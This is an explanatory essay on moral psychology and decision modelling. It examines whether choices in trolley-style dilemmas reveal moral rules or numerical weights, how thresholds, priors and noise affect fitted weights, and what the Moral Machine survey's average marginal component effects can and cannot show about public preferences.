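# Moral rules or moral weights: what choices in dilemmas reveal

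## Weights, rules and thresholds: the basic ideas

In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can save some people only by harming others. Moral philosophers devised the best-known examples from the 1960s onward to test principles. Psychologists later put them to many thousands of people to find out how moral judgment works. The usual format is a forced choice, a question with two options and no way to answer "neither", "equal" or "undecided". A typical question is whether it is right to kill one person to save five.

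A person who says no to killing one person to save five may hold any of three views. She may count killing as so bad that four extra lives do not make up for it, in which case some larger number would. She may accept a constraint against killing that gives way only when the stakes are very high. Or she may hold that nobody may kill an innocent person, whatever the consequences. Only further questions could show which view she holds. Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, in *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, complain that researchers have long read a yes to this one question as consequentialism (only results matter) and a no as its denial. Someone who would kill one to save five, but not one to save two, fits neither pure consequentialism nor an absolute ban, and the standard question cannot identify such a person.

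### The switch and the footbridge

The literature goes back to two cases that Foot (1967) compared in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. In the second, a mob holds five hostages and demands a culprit for a crime, and a judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one person's death would save five. Foot thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man, but expected most readers to be appalled at the idea of framing the innocent man.

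In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaced the driver with a bystander. In what researchers now call the switch case, a trolley is heading for five workmen, and the bystander can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands above the track next to a very heavy man, whose body would stop the trolley if she pushed him off. Thomson thought that the bystander may throw the switch. Everyone she had asked about the footbridge case said that pushing the man would be wrong.

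Both cases sacrifice one person to save five, so people who cared only about the number of deaths would give the same answer to both. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) point to two differences that might matter. The death on the footbridge is the means of saving the five, while the death on the side track is a side effect, and only the footbridge case requires physical force against the victim. They analysed answers from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website built mainly for dilemmas about self-driving cars. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. Everyone in the sample answered both questions, so in the average country at least three in ten people endorsed the sacrifice in the first case and rejected it in the second.

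That 51% is far from Thomson's "everybody". Some of the gap may come from the sample, since visitors chose to take part and roughly a third were young, college-educated men. Some may reflect a real change in attitudes, because Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen in recent decades. The ranking of the two cases is more reliable than the exact percentages, since more people endorsed the switch than the push in every country.

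### Constraints, bans and thresholds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes consequentialism as assessing choices by the states of affairs they bring about. In its simplest form, the right act is the one with the best results. Some consequentialists count only happiness as good, while others include fair distribution or even respect for rights. Deontology holds that some choices are wrong however good their effects. It requires an agent to follow moral norms herself, but not to maximise overall compliance with them.

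The philosopher Robert Nozick called such norms side constraints, meaning moral limits on what one may do that are not themselves weighed against good results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the example of a killer, W, who is about to murder three people. Another person, A, can stop him only by killing B, an innocent fourth person, and on Nozick's view A may not do it. Somebody who wanted as few murders as possible would kill B, so a side constraint differs from a strong dislike of murder. Many philosophers find this paradoxical, because if violations are so terrible, it seems we should keep their number down. Nozick rejected the assumption that wrongs are bad outcomes which add up across people. He argued that each person has only one life, and that another person's gain does not compensate them for losing it.

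An absolutist thinks that a constraint may never be broken, whatever the benefit. The constraint has what the encyclopedia calls "absolute force and not merely great weight". Threshold deontology, which the legal philosopher Michael Moore has defended, holds that a constraint binds until the good at stake is large enough to justify breaking it. A threshold deontologist might forbid torturing an innocent person to save two lives but permit it to save a thousand. The threshold can be a fixed level of disaster, or it can rise with the seriousness of the wrong. Philosophers have long disputed where it should lie and why. Nozick left room for an exception to avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror".

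Two further doctrines concern how a harm comes about. The distinction between doing and allowing says that harm one does is harder to justify than harm one merely fails to prevent. Foot used it to explain her own pair of cases. The driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers, so he should kill as few as he can, whereas the judge would be inflicting an injury in order to bring aid, and the duty not to injure is the stricter one. Thomson's bystander spoils this neat solution. If he leaves the switch alone he kills nobody and only lets five die, and yet most people think he may throw it. (Thomson changed her mind in 2008 and decided that he may not.)

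Under the doctrine of double effect, harm intended as an end or a means is harder to justify than harm foreseen as a side effect. This separates the footbridge case from the switch case, because the plan on the bridge requires the heavy man's body, while the plan at the switch would work just as well if the side track were empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* stresses that even when harm is a side effect, the good must be in proportion to it. In traditional Catholic use, the ban on intentionally killing the innocent is absolute. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a softer version, in which harming people by deliberately involving them in one's plan requires more benefit to offset it, and this makes the doctrine look much like a weight.

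### Weights, probabilities and priorities

A weighted model gives each morally relevant feature a number, adds the numbers up and predicts the choice of the option with the higher total. Suppose that every death counts −1, and that every person whom the chooser herself kills counts a further −*w*. With five lives at stake, the totals (economists call them utilities) are:

- U(refuse) = −5
- U(kill one) = −1 − *w*

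She refuses whenever *w* is greater than 4. If *w* is 10, killing one scores −11 and refusing scores −5, so she refuses. With twelve lives at stake, refusing scores −12, so she kills. Any finite weight therefore implies a threshold. If she must kill *m* people to save *n*, she does so when *n*/*m* is greater than 1 + *w*. If the penalty were instead a flat −*w*, however many people she killed, she would do so when *n* − *m* is greater than *w*. *Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines two kinds of threshold deontologist who match these conditions, one who looks at the ratio of lives saved to lives ended and one who looks at the difference. In choices like these, a person who weighs and a person who respects a constraint up to a threshold behave identically.

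The penalty must apply only to killings the chooser commits. Suppose instead that it applied to every killing, whoever commits it, and that the five are about to be murdered. Killing one would then count as a loss of 1 + *w* and refusing as a loss of 5(1 + *w*), so she would kill whatever the value of *w*. Nelkin and colleagues make essentially this point against attempts to explain refusals by the special badness of killings in general.

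A weighted model can also reproduce the split between the switch and footbridge cases. If the model also subtracts *v* for using someone as a means, with *w* = 2 and *v* = 5, then throwing the switch scores −3, pushing the man scores −8, and doing nothing scores −5. A person with these weights would throw the switch but not push the man. Someone who gives deontological-looking answers may therefore still be weighing.

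The trick depends on choosing the right features, which is hard. Thomson imagines a surgeon who has carelessly poisoned five patients and could save them with the organs of one healthy man. If he does nothing he will have killed five people, and if he operates he will have killed one. A model that counts "people the chooser will have killed" would rank the operation higher, but Thomson thinks he plainly must not perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports another objection, from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. He called the idea that moral factors combine by addition the "Additive Assumption" and asked why they should not combine by multiplication or some other function. Drowning a child for gain seems no worse to most people than watching him drown for the same reason, but in other pairs of cases killing seems far worse than letting die, so a single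 constant *w* cannot fit both.

Real people also waver, and would not always answer the same question in the same way. Modellers therefore usually turn the difference in utility into a probability, most often with the logistic choice rule:

P(kill) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[U(kill) − U(refuse)]))

Here e is the constant 2.718… and β is a positive number that sets how closely choices follow utilities. With β near zero the person chooses almost at random, and with a very large β she almost always takes the better-scoring option. For *w* = 10 and β = 0.5, the probability that she kills one is about 5% when five lives are at stake, 50% at eleven, 62% at twelve and 99% at twenty. The probability never reaches zero, so on this model even a very reluctant person has some chance of saying yes.

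Under strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, a lower-ranked consideration counts only when the options tie on every higher-ranked one. A dictionary sorts words the same way, looking at the second letter only when the first letters match. Someone who gives strict priority to not killing asks first whether she would have to kill anyone, and counts deaths only if the options tie on that. She refuses to kill one person to save five, a thousand or a million. But in another of Foot's examples, one patient needs the whole supply of a scarce drug and five others need a fifth of it each. Neither option requires her to kill anyone, so the options tie and she saves the five.

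No finite *w* can reproduce her choices for every number of lives *n*, since some *n* always exceeds 1 + *w*. But in a study that never goes above a hundred lives, *w* = 1,000 fits all her refusals. Psychologists use the term "protected value" for a value that a person says should not be traded for any amount of another good, and strict priority is a natural way to model one. Strict priority differs from absolutism because it always ranks one option at least as high as the other, while an absolute ban can rule out both.

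### Prediction, process and moral view

Three claims about a person are easy to confuse: that a weighted model predicts her choices, that she weighs lives against each other, and that she believes lives may be weighed. The first is about how well the model fits her choices, the second is about what goes on in her mind before she answers, and the third is about the principle she would stand by. Evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for the others.

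Conway and Kahane, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, disagree about the value of trolley research, but neither thinks that a dilemma answer shows which moral theory a person holds. Among 273 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, self-described consequentialists endorsed sacrificial harm more often than deontologists did. But Conway argues that endorsing the sacrifice does not show that someone is a consequentialist. Psychopathic traits also predict acceptance of the sacrifice, and in those cases acceptance more likely reflects a weak aversion to hurting people than an unusual devotion to the greater good.

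Conway favours a dual-process account, which the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues made popular. It holds that an emotional reaction against causing harm competes with deliberation about outcomes, and that the answer depends on which is stronger at the time. People can therefore say yes to causing harm because they deliberate more or because they feel less aversion, and no because they deliberate less or feel more aversion. Kahane doubts that this explains much as it stands. He observes that nobody needs effort to work out that five is more than one, so it remains unclear what the people who think harder are doing.

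One person's feeling and verdict can also differ. Thomson describes people who are sure that the bystander may throw the switch but are still uncomfortable about it. Researchers who measured only reluctance would misclassify these people as opposed to throwing the switch.

A model can predict every choice without settling which moral view lies behind them. The economist Amartya Sen's work suggests that a sliding threshold may give exactly the same verdicts as a consequentialism that puts extra weight on the agent's own acts. The difference would lie in the reasoning. Someone who weighs reasons counts the five deaths as a reason to kill the one, but finds that reason outweighed. Deontologists borrow from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that a norm can exclude such a reason from the weighing altogether.

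The difference may not matter for forecasting answers to similar questions, but it matters a lot if someone uses the fitted weight to infer what she would accept. A weight of 10 implies that she would kill one person to save twelve, but if she is an absolutist, she would refuse no matter how many people it would save.

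## What a set of choices can and cannot tell apart

### A ratio threshold is also a weight

Any finite weight on killing implies a threshold, and the reverse is also true. Suppose one person accepts a constraint but will kill *k* people to save *s* if *s*/*k* is greater than some number *t*. Since *k* is positive, multiplying both sides by *k* turns her rule into that of a second person, who has no constraints and simply counts each life she takes as *t* times a life saved:

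*s*/*k* > *t* is the same condition as *s* − *tk* > 0

With *t* = 5, both refuse to kill one person to save four, and both agree to kill two to save eleven. They will agree on every other question of this form too, so no quantity of yes-or-no answers can show which of them is answering. (If *w* is the extra penalty for each killing, *t* is simply 1 + *w*.)

Some legal scholars have used this convertibility on purpose. In *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), Zamir and Medina proposed making cost-benefit analysis respect moral constraints by using "threshold functions", which are positive when an act is permissible. Tippit (2014), in *Modeling exogenous moral norms*, reviews these functions alongside several rival models. If B is the benefit of an act and C the harm it does, the multiplicative version is B − K·C, which is the ratio threshold again. The additive version, B − (C + K), subtracts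 a fixed amount for breaking the constraint. A combined version, B − K₂·C − K₁, gives plain consequentialism when K₁ = 0 and K₂ = 1, and moderate deontology at intermediate values. It approximates absolutism when either K₁ or K₂ is very high, but because both are finite, a large enough B still makes the act permissible.

### Rules that give different answers

A threshold on the difference *s* − *k* does part company with a threshold on the ratio, but only if the questions vary the number of people killed. Here are three rules applied to six questions:

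| Question | Ratio above 5 | Difference above 4 | Absolute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 1 to save 5 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Kill 1 to save 6 | kill | kill | refuse |
| Kill 99 to save 100 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Kill 10 to save 20 | refuse | kill | refuse |
| Kill 10 to save 60 | kill | kill | refuse |
| Kill 1 to save 1,000,000 | kill | kill | refuse |

When *k* is 1, a ratio above 5 and a difference above 4 both mean saving at least six people. A survey that always sacrifices one person therefore cannot show which of these rules someone follows, however many lives it puts on the other side. In the combined formula, such a survey reveals only the sum K₁ + K₂. Ryazanov and colleagues therefore varied both the number killed and the number saved, comparing, for instance, killing 1 to save 2 with killing 100 to save 200.

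A difference threshold and a ratio threshold are each equivalent to a weighted model. If choices separate the two, we learn which weighted model fits better, but not whether anybody is weighing.

The absolute ban is the rule that no finite weight can match. Some philosophers would represent it with an infinite one. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of an absolute constraint against lying, which one can restate as each agent assigning infinite disvalue to her own lies. This gets the refusals right, but killing one person and killing two both score minus infinity, so the totals no longer favour killing fewer people when some killing is unavoidable. Strict priority still favours killing fewer, because it compares the number of killings first.

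### How a limited range hides a ban

Suppose an absolutist takes a survey in which breaking a rule would save *d* extra lives, and *d* is never higher than 4. She refuses every time. A modeller gives each extra life a weight of 1 and breaking the rule a weight of −5, so that breaking the rule scores *d* − 5 relative to refusing. This score is at most −1 in the survey, so the model predicts all her answers correctly. At *d* = 6 the score is +1, and the model predicts that she will break the rule, which she would never do.

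Any weight above 4 fits her answers as well as 5 does, including 4.1 and 4,000. Her answers therefore give only a lower bound on the weight, and that bound is 4 because the survey's designer happened to stop there.

A weighted model can also reproduce strict priority among any finite set of features. If there are three yes-or-no considerations, weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce a strict ranking of them, because 4 is more than 2 and 1 together. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for a linear utility function to represent a strict ordering of discrete attributes. So a weighted model can perfectly fit the answers of someone who never trades one consideration off against another.

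A narrow range can also mislead in the opposite direction. Transport researchers often find that some respondents always pick the trip that is best on one feature, such as speed. A commuter who would pay €20 to save an hour values ten minutes at €3.33. If a survey offers her trips of 30, 40 or 50 minutes with fares never more than €1.50 apart, she takes the faster trip every time and seems to give speed strict priority. A €4 difference between trips ten minutes apart would have changed her mind. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, examined such respondents in three Norwegian surveys, which typically varied each feature by about 25% either side of the person's usual trip. Most of these respondents had rated the difference between the best and worst levels of their favoured feature as "very important". Always choosing the faster trip was also more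 common among people with higher incomes and longer journeys, as one would expect if they valued time highly. The researchers concluded that most would give up some of their favoured feature for a large enough gain in another, but that the surveys' ranges were too narrow to show it. They could not rule out that some respondents were just simplifying the task. They also cite several studies in which offering more compensation got more people to trade.

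It is doubtful how far this carries over to killing, because hardly anybody thinks it is forbidden to arrive late, and Killi and colleagues start from the standard economic assumption that people should be willing to trade. But in both cases, an unbroken run of refusals is compatible with either a ban or a large weight, and the modeller's starting assumption determines which one is reported. Deleting the refusers does not solve the problem, because it removes the people whose views are in question. *Non-Trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data* (Hess, Rose and Polak, 2010) criticises the rather ad hoc procedures researchers usually use to identify such respondents, and shows on four datasets that this can affect the estimates.

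### What noise and priors do to a refuser

In practice, modellers rarely fit exact rules. They assume that choices are noisy, usually with the logistic rule, and this makes the absolutist's choices harder to fit. Let the probability of breaking the moral rule be 1 / (1 + e^(*w* − *d*)), where *w* is the penalty for breaking it (so β is fixed at 1). Suppose that she answers twenty questions, five at each value of *d* from 1 to 4, and refuses to break the rule every time. Raising *w* always makes twenty refusals more probable, so the best-fitting *w* is infinite. In a sense this is correct, but fitting software cannot report it as an ordinary estimate.

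The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption about which values of *w* are plausible before seeing her answers. Often the modeller bases it on other respondents. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 2. Given her answers, the most probable value of *w* is then just under 6. Under the fitted model, she has a 51% chance of breaking the rule for six extra lives and a 98% chance for ten. More data of the same kind hardly help. After 400 refusals, the estimate rises only to about 8.5, and she still has an 81% chance of breaking the rule for ten extra lives. The prior pulls her estimate towards the weights of people who trade the rule off against lives, which is sensible if her weight is merely uncertain but wrong if she has no weight.

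A single mistake distorts the estimate in a similar way, even without a prior. If she clicks the wrong button once in the twenty questions, the best-fitting *w* drops from infinity to about 6. Under the logistic rule, a yes is evidence that she is close to her threshold, but her slip would have been just as likely with one extra life at stake as with four. A modeller who suspects such slips can add a small error rate that does not depend on the stakes, so that one stray yes no longer forces the estimate down.

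Noise also makes two ways of writing the ratio rule, which otherwise predict the same choices, predict different probabilities. With *t* = 5 and β = 0.5, a logistic model based on *s* − *tk* gives a 62% chance of killing one to save six and a 99% chance of killing ten to save sixty. A model based on the ratio alone gives the same chance in both cases. Enough repeated answers could show which pattern a person follows, but this wouldn't reveal her moral view, because someone who weighs lives and someone who is unsure whether her threshold has been reached might each show either pattern.

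### Several priorities in one person

So far we have assumed that a person has a single settled view. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, ask what happens when she has several. They study how people want an automated decision rule to behave, using the example of a trolley problem in which the rule must choose which of two groups to spare. One person may want the rule to save as many people as possible, protect her own family, and avoid concentrating the harm on one social group. Their model treats each of these as a "priority" with its own authority and weight. Each priority ranks whole policies from best to worst, but a pairwise question asks her about only one case at a time.

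Some priorities are lost in this translation. Suppose that two goods are to go to two people, A and B, and that she mainly wants each of them to get something. Then A should get the first good if B is getting the second, but not if A is getting the second. These considerations cancel out when she is asked about the first good alone, so this priority gives her no reason to favor either person. Now suppose that A is her relative, and that she gives this egalitarian priority a weight of 0.9 and a priority for family a weight of 0.1. Her answers to single questions will reflect only the family priority. A learner that fits those answers perfectly will recommend giving both goods to A, which scores 0.1 by her own weights, while sharing scores 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that collecting more of these answers cannot fix this, because any egalitarian weight from 0 up to (but not including) 1 would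 produce the same pattern.

In other cases the priority affects a person's choices, but the learner misreads them. Suppose she wants A to receive 60% of the goods and B 40%. With only two goods, giving one to each is the closest she can get. But giving both to B would be further from her target than giving both to A, so when she is asked about one good alone and averages over who might get the other, she leans towards A. A learner who takes her answers at face value concludes that A should get everything.

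An absolute ban on killing does not have this problem, since it applies to each case separately. But someone who looks inconsistent, sacrificing a group in one question and sparing it in the next, may be following a principle about the whole series. A modeller who assumes that each case stands alone will treat these choices as noise.

The other half of the model concerns people who cannot decide. Flanigan and Si keep the reasons for each option separate instead of subtracting them at once. Suppose the reasons for option X add up to 0.45 and those for option Y to 0.40, as they might for a person choosing between her mother and a thousand strangers. Now suppose the totals are 0.05 and 0, as they might be if the trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, so a standard model predicts the same probability of choosing X. In Flanigan and Si's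 model, the person is in conflict in the first case and indifferent in the second. She is indifferent if the sum of the two totals is below one threshold. She is in conflict if the sum is large enough but the difference divided by the sum is below another threshold.

In a standard random-utility model, each option has a score, and people choose the option with the higher score, with some noise. Flanigan and Si prove that models of this kind with a single score for each option, including the logistic model, are equivalent to a special case of their own model, in which each case is judged independently of the others under every priority and both thresholds are zero. A modeller who fits moral weights to forced choices therefore assumes that policies matter only case by case and that, apart from noise, even the slightest imbalance of reasons decides the choice.

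### What a weighted model is still good for

Even if all this is true, a weighted model may be the best available summary for prediction. It needs few numbers, and it will often be right about questions that resemble those already asked. Flanigan and Si's own simulations give this view some support. They simulated choices among candidates with five features, using forty sets of true weights. The simulated people resolved their indecision in ways that departed from the learner's assumptions: by flipping a coin, by following their single most important decisive priority, or by favouring whoever resembled them most.

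The learned weights were badly off, with errors between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. For those who fell back on their top priority, the learner gave that priority too much weight in 38 of 40 runs. The resulting decisions were still nearly as good as the right ones on average, losing between 0.5% and 2.6% of the value at stake. But the worst single decisions lost between 17% and 39% of the most that could be at stake in any one decision.

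This supports the reply less than it seems to, because none of the simulated people had an absolute ban. They all had finite weights and used other rules only when they were undecided. The small average losses show that a weighted model can tolerate some odd behaviour by people who weigh, but they are not evidence about people who don't. For the absolutist, the model's most serious errors come beyond the range the survey tested. Within that range, a ban predicts her answers as well as the weight of 5 does, so even there the fit gives no reason to prefer the weight.

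### Questions that could separate the hypotheses

Widening the range by raising the maximum from 4 extra lives to 1,000 will reveal anyone whose threshold lies between the two. It cannot prove that a person has no threshold, because someone who refuses at 1,000 may have a higher one. Very large numbers are also harder to believe. Ryazanov and colleagues cite evidence that participants often replace outcomes described as certain with lower probabilities of their own, so someone who refuses to kill one person to save a million may doubt that the killing would save them.

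Varying whether the harm is a means or a side effect is more informative if the number of lives at stake also varies. Suppose a person will steer a trolley onto a side track once enough lives are at stake, but refuses to push a man off a bridge at every number tested. A weighted model with an extra penalty for using someone as a means can fit these choices, but it predicts that her willingness to push will also rise at higher numbers. If her willingness to steer rose with the number of lives while her willingness to push stayed flat, that would be good evidence of a constraint, though only within the range tested.

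Choices involving risk offer another way to tell rules from weights. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) points out that strict priority seems unreasonable mainly at the margin, where a trivial disadvantage on the most important feature outweighs a huge advantage on the next. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a rule that ignores differences on the most important feature that fall below a small threshold. Someone who treats killing this way might accept a 0.5% risk of killing a bystander to save one life, but refuse a 2% risk even to save a thousand. The largest risk she will accept does not depend on how many lives she could save, whereas for a person who weighs, it should rise with that number.

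Adding "undecided" as a third option would help with people who can't choose. In Flanigan and Si's simulations with moderate indecision, a learner that could use "undecided" answers needed only about 25 questions to get close to the true weights. After 100 questions its error was 0.014, compared with 0.34 when it discarded those answers and 0.16 with forced choices, even though the forced choices followed exactly the noise model the learner assumed. Distinguishing conflict from indifference added almost no further benefit. Forced choices did better only when indecision was extreme, and Flanigan and Si suspect that those conditions unrealistically favor them. They also warn that real people might say "undecided" to avoid the effort of thinking, and that the gains may shrink when the learner cannot choose its questions. An "undecided" option is not enough to study constraints, because an absolutist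 facing two forbidden acts may firmly believe that both are wrong and needs a way to say so.

Intermediate options, such as sacrificing some people to save some of the others, can also distinguish the views. An absolutist should never accept a compromise that involves killing, while someone who weighs moral considerations may well accept one if each further life saved requires a greater sacrifice than the last. Including these options also allows stricter tests of consistency.

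Repeating the same questions would show where a person's answers vary. Someone who weighs the two sides, or who has a threshold, should change her answers mostly near the point where the sides balance, while an absolutist's occasional slips should be equally common whatever the stakes. But repetition cannot distinguish a weight from a ratio threshold, because the balance point is the same for both.

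Rabin (1995), in *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, distinguishes between valuing something and being constrained by it. He imagines a person deciding whether to buy grapes that may have been picked by exploited workers. One type of buyer subtracts the expected harm from her enjoyment. Another wants only to enjoy the grapes, but obeys a rule against buying when harm is too likely. If the rule's cut-off is the same likelihood of harm at which the first buyer would stop buying, the two behave identically for any fixed belief about the harm.

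Suppose both buyers can find out for free whether the grapes would cause harm. Let the enjoyment be worth 0.4, causing harm count as −1 for the first buyer, and the probability of harm be 0.3. Without the information, the first buyer expects 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. With it, she buys only if the grapes are harmless and expects 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so she wants to know. The rule-follower's rule already permits her to buy, so she expects 0.4 without the information. With it she would expect only 0.28, so she would rather not know. Rabin's rule-follower is selfish apart from her rule, so the test would need reworking for trolley cases, where the benefit goes to strangers and a person might obey the constraint because she believes in it.

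## The Moral Machine survey and its average effects

The largest collection of real people's answers to moral dilemmas comes from the Moral Machine website, which asked about self-driving cars. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories and condensed them into nine averages. Reading these averages as the public's moral weights would be a mistake, partly because of the survey's design and partly because of the arithmetic of averaging.

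### Thirteen dilemmas a session

The site opened in June 2016 and was available in ten languages by March 2017. In each dilemma, a car's brakes have failed, and the car is certain to kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The program fills each group with one to five members from a set of twenty characters, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The visitor sees both outcomes and has to click on one.

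Twelve of the thirteen dilemmas in a session test six features of the characters (species, number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status), with two dilemmas for each feature. Every dilemma also randomly varies three features of the situation, for a total of nine attributes. These three are which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing with or against the light. The thirteenth dilemma is entirely random. Even without the random ones, there are about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a visitor would almost never see the same one twice, and the data can't be used to measure how much a visitor's answers to the same dilemma vary.

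In an age dilemma, both groups are the same size, and each younger character has an older counterpart of the same sex, such as a boy against a man or a man against an elderly man. In a number dilemma, the same characters appear on both sides, and one side has one to four extra. A visitor could therefore face a choice between one child and two old people only in a random dilemma. Because the most lopsided dilemmas set one life against five, the survey can't be used to distinguish a rule against sacrificing someone that gives way when enough lives are at stake from one that never gives way.

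Anyone could take part, and about 2.3 million people did. Of the 492,921 who filled in a survey about themselves, about 70% were men. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match census data, only the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers changed direction or rank. The reweighting assumes, as they acknowledge, that visitors resemble people of the same age, sex, income and education who never came to the site.

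### What visitors chose

The main results take the form of average marginal component effects, or AMCEs. An AMCE is the average change in the probability that respondents choose an option when one of its attributes changes and the others vary at random. Here, choosing means sparing a group. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list all nine values:

| Preference | AMCE | Implied share of dilemmas |
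|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Legal crossers over illegal ones | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Higher status over lower | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fit over less fit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

The last column follows from the AMCEs. Each estimate comes from dilemmas in which the two sides differ on the attribute, and the visitor spares exactly one side. If visitors spare the younger group with probability *p*, they spare the older group with probability 1 − *p*, so the AMCE is 2*p* − 1. An AMCE of 0.49 gives *p* = 0.745. Even for the strongest of the nine preferences, sparing humans over animals, visitors saved the animals in about one in five of the relevant dilemmas.

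Awad and colleagues also computed the nine AMCEs separately for each of 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and grouped the countries by similarity. They found three clusters: a Western one (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and a Southern one (Latin America, France and some territories with French ties). The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern one. Because these are still averages, a lower value for age could mean that most people in a country care about age a little less, or that fewer people care about it at all.

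### An average effect by hand

Social scientists call a survey of this kind a conjoint experiment. Respondents choose between profiles (of election candidates, job offers or, here, potential victims) that differ in several randomly varied attributes. The political scientists Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto introduced the AMCE for such experiments in 2014. Applied to age, the definition in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) comes to this:

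AMCE = Σ π(a) × [Y(young, a) − Y(old, a)]

Here *a* is one combination of a group's other attributes, and π(*a*) is the probability of that combination. Y(young, *a*) is the probability that a randomly chosen respondent spares a young group with those attributes, averaged over the possible opposing groups. The sum is over all combinations.

An invented example with a single other attribute, the crossing signal, shows how this works. Young groups always face old ones.

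| Signal for the group | Spared if young | Spared if old | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (other group has red) | 90% | 60% | 0.30 |
| Red (other group has green) | 40% | 10% | 0.30 |
| No signals | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |

The entries must be consistent with each other. If respondents spare a young group with a green light 90% of the time, they spare the old group opposite, which has a red light, 10% of the time. When the three situations are equally common, the AMCE is (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.60)/3 = 0.40. If 80% of the dilemmas have no signals and the other two situations make up 10% each, the same respondents with the same views produce an AMCE of 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.48 = 0.54.

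The real survey showed dilemmas without signals more often than the others. Awad and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the answers as though all the situations had been equally common. Without the correction, they note, the results would have depended on frequencies they had chosen themselves, which do not match those on real roads. Equal frequencies do not match real roads either, but they are easy to state.

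The AMCE is popular because it needs few assumptions. The program assigns attributes at random, so a researcher can estimate the effect of age by comparing how often respondents spare young groups and old ones. She needs no logistic rule or theory of how respondents decide, but for the same reason she learns little about their decision process. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that visitors were free to weigh all nine attributes or to follow a simple rule such as "let the car always go onward".

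### What an effect of 0.49 can hide

Two different populations would both produce an age effect of 0.49. In the first, everybody gives age some weight, and each person spares the younger group in 74.5% of age dilemmas. In the second, 49% of people always spare the younger group, while the other 51% ignore age and so spare it half the time. The second population therefore also spares the younger group in 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.745 of the dilemmas. But nobody in it has an age effect near 0.49, because 49% have an effect of 1, as someone who gave strict priority to the young would, and the rest have an effect of 0.

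Averaging treats refusers in much the same way. A person who always lets the car stay on course may think it forbidden to steer a car into people, however many others that would save. Her personal effect for staying on course is 1, and her effect for everything else is 0, because chance decides which group is in the way. If 20% of people follow her rule and 80% always save the larger group, the AMCE is 0.80 for number and 0.20 for inaction. Nobody in this population weighs numbers against swerving, but a reader could take these averages to describe a public that cares a lot about numbers and mildly dislikes swerving.

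The average effect alone doesn't show how many visitors followed the rule. If nobody likes swerving for its own sake, the AMCE of 0.06 for inaction means that at most 6% did. If some visitors do prefer to swerve, they partly cancel out those who refused to, so more than 6% could have followed the rule.

It can even hide which side most people are on. Imagine that 40% of respondents always spare the young. The other 60% favour the old, but only as a tie-breaker, when nothing else about the dilemma decides the matter for them, which happens in a tenth of cases. In the remaining nine tenths they go by other considerations, which favour the young and the old equally often. They therefore spare the old group in 0.45 + 0.10 = 55% of dilemmas and the young group in 45%, so each of them has an age effect of −0.10. The AMCE is

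0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × (−0.10) = 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34

in favour of the young, although most people favour the old.

### The dispute over majorities

In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) draw attention to this kind of reversal. They observe that political scientists often interpret conjoint results as showing what a majority wants. They prove that the AMCE can indicate the opposite of the majority's preference, even when every respondent is individually rational, and they show how to bound the share of respondents who prefer a given feature.

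No visitor's personal effect in the Moral Machine can be higher than 1, so an average of 0.49 for sparing the young means that at least 49% of visitors favour the young to some degree (counting those who made more decisions more heavily). By the same reasoning, at least 58% favour humans over pets and at least 51% favour more lives over fewer. The average for women over men implies only that at least 12% favour women, so a large majority could still slightly favour men.

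The groups in age dilemmas are also always equal in number, so only the considerations that still vary, such as the signals or the need to swerve, can override age. Someone who considers age only when the numbers are equal will appear to care about it intensely. The AMCE of 0.49 therefore doesn't measure how often age would decide a case in which the numbers differ.

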